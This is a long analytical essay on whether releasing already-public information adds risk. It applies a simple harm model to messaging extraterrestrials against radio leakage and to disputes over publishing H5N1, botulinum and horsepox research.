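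A release that repeats public information can still add risk if it remains available after the original source is withdrawn. Officials eventually took the mistakenly declassified bomb reports off the library shelf at Los Alamos. If a magazine had reprinted them a week earlier, it could have said that they were already public, but removing them would then have achieved much less. The same applies to an AI service that people can trick into giving harmful answers. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' model fixes such problems, or restricts access, within a month. If someone published an equally capable open-weight model before then, the harmful answers would remain available permanently.

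The opposite case is information that isn't public yet but soon will be. Here the extra months of harm have to be set against whatever defenders gain from the earlier warning. Let T be the number of months by which the release is early, h the monthly harm once the information is public, s the monthly harm from people who already use it secretly, and G the harm that defenders avoid because they hear of it sooner. Then

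change in total harm = T × (h − s) − G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher finds a way to break into a payment system and that another group will publish the same method in six months. A few criminals already know the method and steal £3 million a month. Once it is public, attacks will cost £10 million a month. If no defence is possible, publishing now adds £7 million a month for six months, or £42 million. After that, monthly losses are the same whether or not the researcher published, but the extra £42 million is still lost.

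Now suppose that defenders can stop the attacks completely four months after they learn of the method. The researcher has three options:

| What the researcher does | Total harm before the defence is ready |
|---|---|
| Publishes now | 4 × £10 million = £40 million |
| Stays silent until the other group publishes | 6 × £3 million + 4 × £10 million = £58 million |
| Tells only the defenders now | 4 × £3 million = £12 million |

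Publishing now is £18 million better than staying silent because the defence arrives six months sooner and cuts short the secret thefts. Without the secret thefts, each choice would have cost £40 million, though at different dates. A private warning is by far the best of the three options, provided that the defenders act on it and it doesn't leak.

The result depends on how much publication speeds up the defence. With these figures, publication has to bring the defence forward by more than 4.2 months to reduce the total harm. If defenders were already at work and would have finished in the seventh month, publishing now would gain them only three months. It would prevent £30 million of harm but cause £42 million, a net increase of £12 million.

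Assuming that harm is the same every month is another simplification. If defences are improving for other reasons, an early release exposes people while they are least protected. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that better defences and greater resilience could keep marginal risk low even as AI models become more capable. But waiting could also increase the harm if more people come to depend on the vulnerable system.

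Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication often helps defenders in computer security, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it over the internet. They are more doubtful about publishing research on biological viruses, because some are very hard to vaccinate against. They also describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He said that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed short of replacing the master-key system. An early warning helped the owners of those buildings less, because they would have had to change the locks.

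## Have radio leaks already revealed Earth?

The owners of those buildings could eventually change the locks, but nobody can move Earth. A hostile civilisation that learned our position from a radio signal could use it for as long as it liked. Enthusiasts for METI, the deliberate messaging of other civilisations, answer that we gave our position away long ago. METI International (2017), which Douglas Vakoch founded to send such messages, advertised a conference session by observing that our radio and television programmes had travelled almost 100 light years, and asked whether anyone out there already knew about us. (A light year is the distance that light or a radio wave covers in a year. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away.)

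Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which listens for alien signals, wrote in 2010 that any aliens within a few hundred light years could detect us with an antenna "the size of Chicago". Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio scientist who sent several interstellar messages from a 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea, calculated in *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization* (2008) that aliens were a million times more likely to detect the radar that astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids than to detect the messages.

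Critics of METI, the practice of sending deliberate messages to other stars, think the leaks are faint and that their opponents use them to excuse something new and much louder. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, concluded that "we have not announced ourselves" by leakage or by the messages sent so far, and asked for a moratorium on METI. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin and John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute, signed a joint letter, *METI* (Benford, Benford and colleagues, 2017), objecting to plans for powerful messages aimed at nearby stars. Gertz had already reviewed the arguments for METI in *Reviewing METI* (2016). According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), he compared the senders to "someone who cultures and releases anthrax" and wanted governments to ban deliberate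 signals to other stars stronger than a television broadcast, which would make ordinary leakage the limit.

### What the air reveals

Part of the claim concerns the atmosphere. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, report the argument that a distant astronomer could find signs of life in the sunlight that Earth reflects. Oxygen has been building up in the air for about 2.4 billion years, so nobody could hide it now. But beyond about 1,000 light years, matter between the stars makes a feature such as ozone hard to identify, according to *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008).

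Oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been evidence of life for over two billion years, so a civilisation that attacked every living planet within its reach has had that long to attack Earth. The remaining fear is of a civilisation that reacts only to evidence of technology, such as a radio message, perhaps because it expects a rival.

Pollution and artificial light could reveal Earth, but only at short range. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) estimated how far away present or planned human instruments could detect a copy of Earth. A planned six-metre space telescope could detect nitrogen dioxide, which comes partly from vehicles and power stations, up to 5.7 light years away if it watched for 300 hours. It could detect city lights only out to 0.036 light years, less than a hundredth of the way to the nearest star.

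### How far a signal can be heard

Radio carries much further. A transmitter's effective radiated power is its actual power multiplied by its gain, which measures how tightly the antenna focuses the signal. At a distance d, that power is the same as if it had spread evenly over a sphere of area 4πd². If E is the effective radiated power and F is the weakest flux (power per square metre) that the listener can detect, the greatest distance is

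d = √(E / (4πF))

F depends on the listener. Sheikh and colleagues' method amounts to

F = k × N × √(B / t)

where k is how far the signal must stand out from the noise, N is the receiver's noise level, B is the range of frequencies over which the signal spreads, and t is the listening time. A pure tone is therefore much easier to detect than a television picture or a phone call of the same power. Doubling the range takes four times the effective power or 16 times the listening time.

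Their receiver combines 133 dishes of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a telescope under construction, with 64 dishes of the existing MeerKAT array in South Africa. Its noise level is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz. For a signal 0.01 hertz wide that must reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 in an hour of listening, F is about 1.25 × 10⁻²⁸ watts per square metre. The radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, had an effective power of 20 trillion watts. With these values for F and power, the formula gives a range of about 12,000 light years.

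If one transmitter has 10,000 times the effective power of another, its signal reaches 100 times as far (√10,000). If both broadcast in all directions, the stronger signal fills a million times the volume of space (100³).

However, strong transmitters usually get most of their effective power by focusing. If the whole factor of 10,000 came from a narrower beam, the beam would cover one ten-thousandth as much sky, and the signal would fill 100 times the volume instead of a million times. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also multiply by the fraction of time the transmitter is on. If the focused transmitter worked only 1% of the time and the other ran continuously, their volumes would be equal.

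Even when the two fill equal volumes of space, the steady broadcast reaches everyone nearby, while the beam reaches a few places up to 100 times further away. In Haqq-Misra and colleagues' comparison, the Arecibo radar reaches 4,000 times as far as the carrier wave of a television station (the steady tone at the centre of its broadcast), but fills only about 30 times the volume. Even that figure overstates the difference in stars reached, because the Galaxy is a thin disc and a beam that leaves it passes few further stars.

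### From television to planetary radar

The two camps nearly agree about television. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that an antenna array of one square kilometre could detect a station's carrier wave from 50 light years away, and Billingham and Benford calculate that a listener at that distance would need about that area. Billingham and Benford add that the signal would be about 70 times too faint for Parkes, a large Australian radio telescope, to detect even from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. The two camps differ mainly over whether anyone nearby is likely to have a square-kilometre antenna. The owner of one still could not watch the programmes, because their signal is spread over far more frequencies than the carrier wave.

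Billingham and Benford argued that Shostak's Chicago-sized antenna was absurd because it would cost $60 trillion, not far below the world's yearly output at the time. But they used an area of 24,800 square kilometres, roughly that of the metropolitan region. The city covers about 600 square kilometres, which would cut the price to about $1.5 trillion. Their own figure for 50 light years implies that 36 square kilometres would be enough at 300 light years. At their price per square metre, that would cost about $86 billion, which seems affordable for a civilisation able to threaten us.

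Mobile phone masts are individually weak, but there are millions of them. *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur, 2023) adds up their signals as Earth turns and finds a peak of about 4 billion watts. It calculates that such a signal would need a power of 1.4 × 10¹³ watts for the Green Bank Telescope, a 100-metre dish in West Virginia, to detect it from 10 light years away in five minutes. The completed SKA could detect a signal of about 3 × 10¹¹ watts from the same distance with several hours of listening. By the formula, Green Bank could therefore detect the masts from about 0.2 light years away, and the SKA from about 1.2.

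Sheikh and colleagues estimate a detection range of 4 light years for the masts, but their formula gives only about 0.8 light years for the 20-megahertz signal width they mention. None of these distances reaches the nearest star. A listener would also have to distinguish the masts from the Sun, whose radio emission can be several orders of magnitude stronger.

Estimates for airport radar are much further apart. In Centauri Dreams' *Whispering At The Stars* (2017), Benford insisted that nobody could hear San Francisco airport's radar beyond the Moon. *How far are Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence after Kepler?* (2016) put the range of an airport radar at 30 light years if the listener had the SKA. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) summarised preliminary results that Saide and Garrett presented at a conference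 that year. The pair estimated the combined power of the world's airport radars at 2 × 10¹⁵ watts and their range at 200 light years for a telescope like Green Bank.

Saide and Garrett's combined figure of 2 × 10¹⁵ watts needs care. *Rotational Doppler Cartography of Technosignatures on Unresolved Planets* (2026) gives a typical airport radar an effective power of about 10¹⁰ watts, so it would take 200,000 of them, all pointing at the listener, to reach that total. Saide and Garrett must have assumed stronger radars or added them up differently. With the sensitivity that Saide and colleagues assumed for Green Bank and the masts, one 10¹⁰-watt radar would be detectable at about a quarter of a light year, which is millions of times further than the Moon but short of the nearest star.

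The transmitters that NASA uses to command distant spacecraft are more likely to reach someone. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, analysed 20 years of transmission schedules. With half an hour of observing, the Green Bank telescope could detect a typical transmission from about 23 light years away, and 128 known systems of stars or brown dwarfs (bodies too small to shine as stars do) lie within that distance. The beams crossed only about 15% of the sky, mostly near the plane of the planets' orbits. If those systems are evenly spread, about 19 of them have been in a beam.

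Sheikh and colleagues put the same network's range at 65 light years, using a more sensitive receiver and a much purer tone. But they also used an effective power for the network less than one four-hundredth of what Fan and colleagues' figures imply, so 65 light years is probably too low for a tone that pure.

Planetary radar is the strongest support for the claim that the information is already out, and its use has continued since the loss of Arecibo. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) reports that its author sent more than 85 hours of powerful single-frequency signals from a 70-metre dish over about 20 years, but it calls the chance of detecting another civilisation's accidental radar small.

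In 1974, astronomers sent a message lasting just under three minutes from Arecibo towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The message had the power of planetary radar, but that power was spread over about 10 hertz. The formula gives the message a range of about 1,000 light years with Sheikh and colleagues' receiver, so a listener in M13 would need a receiver more than 600 times as sensitive.

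| Signal | Effective power (watts) | Assumed receiver | Range (light years) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One television carrier wave | 3 × 10⁶ | One square kilometre of antennas | 50 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
| Mobile masts, peak | 4 × 10⁹ | Green Bank, 5 minutes | 0.2 | Calculated from Saide and colleagues |
| Mobile masts, peak | 4 × 10⁹ | SKA dishes with MeerKAT, 1 hour | 4 | Sheikh and colleagues |
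| Airport radars, combined | 2 × 10¹⁵ | Similar to Green Bank | 200 | Royal Astronomical Society |
| Typical command to a spacecraft | 4 × 10¹¹ | Green Bank, 30 minutes | 23 | Fan and colleagues |
| Planetary radar, pure tone | 2 × 10¹³ | SKA dishes with MeerKAT, 1 hour | 12,000 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Arecibo message, 1974 | 2 × 10¹³ | SKA dishes with MeerKAT, 3 minutes | About 1,000 | The formula above |

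### Is radar a million times more revealing than messages?

Zaitsev counted about 1,400 sets of radar transmissions and 16 sets of messages. The radar transmissions covered 2,000 times as much sky as the messages and lasted 500 times as long in total. He multiplied the two ratios to get a million. He did not specify a receiver, but the comparison may not need one, because the same few dishes sent both kinds of signal.

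Multiplying 2,000 by 500 to get a million counts the extra radar twice. A listener at a random place in the sky who watches Earth constantly will notice us if any beam ever passes, so only the area of sky the beams cover matters, and radar is 2,000 times more likely to be what reveals us. A listener who looks for a single moment will notice us only if a beam is pointing at them at that moment. If the beams are equally wide, the chance of that depends on the total transmitting time, which makes radar 500 times more likely to be what reveals us.

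People also aim messages at stars, whereas they aim radar at asteroids and planets. Billingham and Benford estimate that about 2,000 reasonably Sun-like stars lie within 100 light years and that the Arecibo beam covered about one hundred-thousandth of the sky. A beam in a random direction would have a 2% chance of including one of those stars, while a well-aimed message is certain to include its target. For these stars, radar's advantage falls from a factor of 500 to about 10. The advantage is larger for more distant stars, because a radar beam passes many of them as it continues for thousands of light years.

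Billingham and Benford's own calculation errs the other way. They multiplied the 2% by the one hour a year in which Arecibo sent its most detectable tone, and got odds of one in half a million that anyone would intercept it. They thought even this was too high, because the radar pointed mostly along the plane of the planets. But the calculation gives the chance that the tone is heading for a nearby star at a given moment, and over decades radar points in many directions. According to Zaitsev's figures, the beams had covered about 0.2% of the sky by 2008. If the directions were random, that would include about four of the 2,000 stars.

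Zaitsev concluded that worrying about METI was "meaningless" and that the radar dishes should remain available for more messages. Even with the right arithmetic, his comparison shows only that 16 short sets of messages added little to decades of radar, which doesn't support his conclusion. A programme that spent as many hours transmitting to nearby stars as astronomers had spent transmitting radar would add a great deal.

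### Which listener?

A better receiver extends the range of every signal by the same factor. A receiver 100 times as sensitive would detect every signal in the table from ten times as far away, so the range for television would be 500 light years. Leakage would then have made Earth detectable from many more stars, and the claim that the information is already out would be stronger.

A message as strong as the Arecibo radar would newly reveal Earth to a civilisation 50 light years away only if that civilisation's receivers could detect the message but not our television. Weaker receivers would detect neither, and better ones would already have picked up television, so the message would not be the first evidence of technology here. The range of receivers that would detect only the message is very wide, because the radar's effective power is almost seven million times that of the television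 carrier. Our own telescopes fall within it. At 50 light years they could detect planetary radar if it pointed at them, but not television or mobile masts.

People who think leakage has already exposed us have a good argument. A civilisation able to cross interstellar space and attack us, the kind Zaitsev was writing about, would probably have far better receivers than ours. If it lives nearby and has been watching, one more message may well add nothing to the danger.

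But it might not have been watching. Someone has to point a large antenna at the Sun, an ordinary star, at the right time and frequency, and then recognise what it picks up. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) treats a planet's combined leakage as a faint glow that astronomers would have to tell apart from natural radio sources. Shostak himself wrote in 2011 that it was "unrealistic" to assume that leakage automatically amounted to a reply from Earth.

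### What a deliberate message adds

Most of the places where past signals could reveal us have not received them yet. Planetary radar is only decades old, so its signals have travelled only tens of light years of the 12,000 over which they could be detected. They will keep travelling whether or not anyone sends another message.

But a radio signal passes each star only once, whereas a paper in a library stays available. The Arecibo message is less than three light minutes long and still moving outwards, so anyone who wasn't listening when it passed has missed it. A new message gives them another chance and can go in directions that no earlier beam has covered. The sender can also repeat it and choose a tone that is easy to recognise as artificial.

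Past messages made little use of these advantages. Billingham and Benford examined Cosmic Call, which Zaitsev sent in 1999 to stars between 32 and 70 light years away. A dish like his own could read the message only within 3 light years, and an SKA-sized telescope only within 19. If they added up the signal over four hours, the two receivers could detect the transmission from as far as 108 and 648 light years away, respectively, but would lose its content. An alien astronomer near one of the target stars might therefore learn that we exist without being able to read the message.

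Haqq-Misra and colleagues argued that weak or brief messages should continue for their educational value, because radio leakage swamps them and they add nothing to the chance of detection. Powerful, sustained messages do increase that chance, with consequences that the researchers declined to estimate. Lone Signal, a company that sent customers' messages into space, funded the study and asked them to include its transmitter. They reported that they had worked independently, and their results were unfavourable to the company. They found that a square kilometre of antennas could detect its signal only within 1.5 light years.

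A serious attempt to message other stars would use a much more powerful signal. *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* estimates that reaching beyond 1,000 light years would take an effective power above 10¹⁷ watts, 5,000 times Arecibo's. Billingham and Benford put the cost of a 1,000-light-year beacon at $1.2 billion to $6.8 billion, so nobody is likely to build one casually. They also expect future systems for beaming power to spacecraft to reach about 10¹⁷ watts. If they are right, critics of METI will have to worry about ordinary space industry too.

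Supporters of METI have trouble explaining why anyone should send a message if aliens already know about us. According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, Vakoch answers that a message would test whether a deliberate signal elicits a reply, since other civilisations might be aware of us and waiting for an invitation. This reason is coherent, but it assumes that a message can change what aliens do even when it tells them nothing new about where we are. If a message can bring a friendly reply that leakage would not have brought, it might also bring a hostile one, so anyone who gives this reason cannot also say that the message makes no difference.

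The content of a transmission also matters. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) points out that successful messengers would have chosen the first message and made themselves humanity's representatives before anyone else could discuss it. Television and radar leaks leave open what the first message will say and who will represent humanity.

### The rules

The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) has completed the first major overhaul in over 15 years of its principles for what scientists should do if they detect another civilisation. It first adopted such principles in 1989, and the new *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June 2026, replaces the 2010 version. The declaration says that after a confirmed detection nobody should reply until international consultations, through the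 United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, have considered whether to reply and what to say. A separate agreement is supposed to set out how these consultations would work.

Under the declaration, astronomers who hear from another civilisation should wait for the world's advice before answering. A footnote says the declaration does not address METI before a detection, so this does not apply to someone who wants to transmit first. Billingham and Benford had argued in 2011 that consultation was even more important before a detection, when we would know nothing about who might be listening. But a first message may well reach nobody, whereas a reply would go to a listener known to exist.

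Attempts to close this gap have made little progress. In 2000, the academy proposed that the United Nations set up an international process for decisions about such transmissions, and according to Benford and colleagues, the UN "noted the report and filed it". Gertz (2017) called for agency regulations, national laws and treaties to govern both listening and messaging. The academy's declaration is guidance for researchers and would not bind a private company or a wealthy enthusiast, and for now a single group with access to a large enough dish can decide for everyone whether to transmit.

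## Did publishing dangerous pathogen research add to what was known?

A biologist who wants to publish research on a dangerous pathogen has to convince a journal's editors, and sometimes a review board. The best-known board is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which has advised the US government since 2005 on dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or harm. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the NSABB has no legal authority over what journals publish. In its most important case, however, the editors waited for its advice.

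### Two bird-flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of flu that mostly infects birds and occasionally infects people who handle them. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The virus did not spread easily between people. A strain that spread easily and remained as deadly could have caused a terrible pandemic, but in 2011 scientists did not know whether H5N1 could change in this way.

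The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid two teams to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

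Fouchier announced his main finding at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, well before his paper appeared. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid", the result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". So when eight members of the board received the manuscripts in October, people who followed flu research already knew that such a virus was possible. The manuscripts added the specific genetic changes and how each team had arrived at them.

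After reviewing the papers for more than five weeks, the board recommended on 21 November that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before. In a joint statement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members wrote that the details could help "some person, organization, or government" develop similar viruses for harmful purposes. They unanimously judged that full publication would do more harm than good.

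Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first very uncomfortable with redacting scientific papers. He changed his mind when the evidence convinced him the work was too easy to repeat. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, he and his colleagues did not want to "put a recipe out there".

### The case that enough was already known

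Kawaoka replied in *Nature* in January 2012 that enough information was already available for someone to make a transmissible virus of this kind, according to CIDRAP News' *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012). He argued that leaving out the details would not remove the danger but would make the information harder for legitimate scientists to get. He also disclosed that his virus, a hybrid with a milder human flu, had not killed any ferrets and that existing vaccines and drugs worked against it.

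The following month, the WHO brought together 22 people, most of them academic flu researchers, in Geneva. Some argued that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out whatever a journal had removed, because neither team had used novel methods. The group favoured publishing both papers in full.

Casadevall and the Geneva researchers relied on much the same fact, that the techniques were familiar. Casadevall thought this made the details dangerous because many people could follow them, while the Geneva researchers thought it made secrecy pointless because experts could reconstruct the details. They could both have been right, since they had different readers in mind. An experienced flu laboratory might have filled the gaps in a redacted paper fairly quickly. Someone with less training might have been able to follow the full paper but not to reconstruct it, and publication would have made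 a real difference to that person. Nobody at the time estimated how many such people there were.

Kawaoka's claim that the public literature already contained everything necessary is also hard to reconcile with the importance of his own result, since flu scientists had been unsure whether a virus like this could exist. He could have answered that the literature became sufficient once people knew the attempt was not hopeless, which they had known since Fouchier's talk at the Malta conference. But that would mean the talk itself had added to the risk.

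### The second vote

Both teams revised their papers, and the board reviewed the new versions on 29 and 30 March 2012 at NIH's request. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

One reason was that Fouchier's virus now seemed less deadly. His first accounts had left the impression that it killed every infected ferret. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) quoted Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, as saying that the virus had killed only ferrets that researchers had directly given extremely high doses, not those that caught it from one another through the air. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the data were not "immediately enabling", because the changes did not appear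 to produce a virus that was both highly lethal to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air.

This argument differs from Kawaoka's because it does not depend on whether anyone had already published something similar. The majority said the recipe made something less dangerous than they had feared. They added that the paper should not include any further information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

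A classified briefing by intelligence officials came closer to addressing marginal risk. That April, the board's acting chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, told a Senate committee that the briefing had left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that refusing to publish would probably have undesirable political consequences (*Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, 2012). But because the briefing is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the officials thought that the information was already available, that nobody wanted to use it, or that nobody could.

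The members also learned that their original plan would not work. The NIH director, Francis Collins, told them that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up restricted access quickly. Poorer countries with H5N1 outbreaks had agreed to share virus samples in return for a share of the benefits, and they could see redaction as breaking that agreement. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none. Keim and several other members would still have preferred controlled access, and Keim said that even the 12 who voted to publish Fouchier's paper were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. Their votes are therefore poor evidence that they thought publication added no risk.

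Members had also heard new evidence from the field that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters doubted this would happen soon. In 2011, laboratories worldwide submitted partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples to the main public database, often months or years after collecting them. The dissenters also thought Fouchier's virus still looked as dangerous as the natural strain and that his paper would directly help someone misuse it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no data to convince him otherwise.

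### Complaints about the process

Michael Osterholm, another dissenter, complained to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) covered the dispute for CIDRAP News, which his research centre publishes. Osterholm wrote that officials had designed the agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not suggest a sinister motive. He objected that the experts who told the board how hard the work would be to copy did the same kind of research and had a stake in the decision. He called the security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard, partly because it ignored scientists who might repeat the experiments without proper precautions. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a further, unpublished result, which Osterholm expected to restart the same argument.

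CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises a letter in which NIH's Amy Patterson rejected the charge. She wrote that staff had sent members the draft agenda a week in advance and could find no comments from Osterholm, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She also said that the board consisted of impartial experts, who had discussed at length whether the papers would help a malicious reader. This answers only part of the complaint, because an impartial board can still depend on witnesses with a stake in the outcome for technical judgements, such as how much skill someone would need to copy the work.

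Some observers also objected that the board worked under NIH, which had funded both experiments and many of the members' own research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted for publishing both papers, admitted that this conflict had crossed his mind but said he had followed his conscience. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget (Ehrlich 2014, in *H5N1*). An agency that had funded a piece of research would play only a limited part in the commission's discussion of it.

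*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June, alongside eight essays on the risks and benefits of such work, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public*.

### Poisoned milk

Seven years earlier, the argument that the information was already public had been more successful in a dispute over a paper about milk. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modelled what would happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison, into the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper in May 2005. The US health department called it a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to withdraw it, according to a newsletter from the FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005). HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison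 Milk Supply With Botulism* quoted the department's objection that it, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences.

The journal published the paper without substantive changes after a delay of about a month (Check, 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). Alberts, then president of the Academy, defended the decision in an editorial, arguing that anything in the paper that might help a terrorist was already easy to find on the web, and that a public warning would push the dairy industry to protect itself. The paper's own contribution was an estimate of how many people such an attack could poison.

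Wein had pointed out that a manual for making the toxin was circulating on jihadist websites, which seemed to support the claim that the dangerous information was already public. Milton Leitenberg and George Smith, two security analysts, had read the manual and thought its usefulness "greatly exaggerated". In a rejoinder on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, they said that it left out essential steps and assumed equipment and experience that jihadist groups did not have. They also rejected the idea that the paper was a road map, because it was a mathematical model based on the assumption that terrorists could make the toxin.

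If they were right, publication was fairly safe, mainly because an attacker would still have lacked the skill that written instructions rarely convey. This reason differs from Alberts', because it would mean that neither the web nor the paper gave terrorists what they needed. The paper could still have done harm by drawing attention to milk as a target, but withdrawing it in June would have done little to prevent this, because Wein had also described the threat in *The New York Times*.

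Leitenberg and Smith also said that three of the paper's assumptions could each be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the true toll might be a billionth of the estimate. That is an extreme case, since all three would have to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. Their more practical point was that milk processors had quietly raised their pasteurisation times and temperatures about a year earlier, which would destroy much more of any toxin. Wein accepted that such changes might lower his figures, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005).

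### A toxin that turned out to be less alarming

In 2013 researchers at California's health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick baby. Existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise it. After consulting several government agencies, the researchers published their findings in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the toxin's genetic sequence, which they planned to withhold until a treatment existed.

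The paper reported that the toxin existed and appeared untreatable, but left out the sequence, which someone would need to copy the toxin. The sequence was not already public, so based on what the researchers knew in 2013, releasing it would have added to the risk.

Later tests at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it after all. The sequence has since become public. The researchers' caution had therefore prevented much less harm than it seemed to at the time, but they could correct that mistake by releasing the sequence, whereas they could not have taken it back if they had published at once and the first tests had been right. Withholding it also meant that scientists who had only the published papers could not check the alarming claim for themselves.

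### Horsepox and the value of a working example

The horsepox paper, published in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018, is the clearest case of a release that added to what was known even though its authors could truthfully say the principle was old. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta, working with a pharmaceutical company, assembled the virus from synthetic DNA and hoped to develop it as a vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions in the twentieth century before vaccination eliminated it.

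Evans argued that scientists had known for years that this was possible. Another team had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the techniques had improved a great deal since. The journal's committee on dual-use research decided that the paper's benefits outweighed its risks.

Critics, including the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, replied that a pox virus is far larger and harder to assemble than poliovirus, and that nobody had assembled one before. The paper gave someone who wanted to recreate smallpox a published account of the approach working on a closely related virus, where previously they would have had to rely on an expert's opinion that it should work. The critics also doubted the benefit, since safe smallpox vaccines already existed.

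Critics have a stronger argument when they say the paper showed that the work could be done, which would matter to an attacker deciding whether to spend years on it. But they did not show how many groups were capable of following the example and had held back only because they doubted it could work. Evans had also described the result to a WHO committee in 2016, and *Science* had reported it in 2017, so the feasibility of the work was already public when the paper was published.

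*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists these two viruses, along with the 1918 flu and another bird flu, H7N1, as cases in which reviewers ultimately favoured publication. It also notes that only a minority of life-science journals have written policies for assessing such risks. The reviewers' agreement offers limited reassurance, because editors will usually publish a paper they can neither classify nor workably restrict, whether or not the information was already available. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a US directive of 1985 leaves basic research either open or classified unless export controls apply.

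### Did publication change what anyone did?

No public evidence connects any attack, or any attempted attack, with the bird-flu, milk or horsepox papers. We would expect this whether the papers added no risk or a small risk of something catastrophic. If, to use an invented number, the bird-flu papers raised the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic by one in 1,000, there would still have been a 98.6% chance that they led to none in the 14 years since. The Congressional Research Service found no generally accepted method for working out the probabilities in advance.

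Flu researchers and the US government also changed their behaviour before publication. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a pause in experiments of this kind and later extended it. On the first day of the board's second meeting, the US government issued a policy requiring its agencies to look for dual-use risks in the research they fund. Neither step depended on the details in the two papers, since the journals had not yet published them. Similarly, milk processors had improved pasteurisation before Wein and Liu's paper appeared, so that improvement cannot be a benefit of publishing it.

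Some scientists who monitor flu say the bird-flu findings helped them. Stacey Schultz-Cherry and colleagues wrote in *mBio* in 2014 that results from gain-of-function experiments had informed decisions about which strains to prepare vaccines against. They do that job, but their field also has an interest in continuing the research. Their account doesn't establish how much they would have lost if they had received the same details in confidence, as the board had first proposed.

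Other researchers went on to do similar experiments, including the H7N1 work. No public evidence settles whether they were following Fouchier's and Kawaoka's example or were already planning such work.

### The risk of an accident

Even if the bird-flu papers had never been published, the viruses would still have been in Rotterdam and Madison. Making and keeping a dangerous virus creates the risk of a laboratory accident, whether or not anyone reads about the work. So the claim that the information was already public cannot justify the experiment. A scientist who says that a paper contains nothing new still has to explain why the virus was worth making.

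Publication can add to the risk of accidents by leading more laboratories to make the same virus. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board worried about accidents in laboratories that repeated the experiments, but at first it worried more about deliberate misuse.

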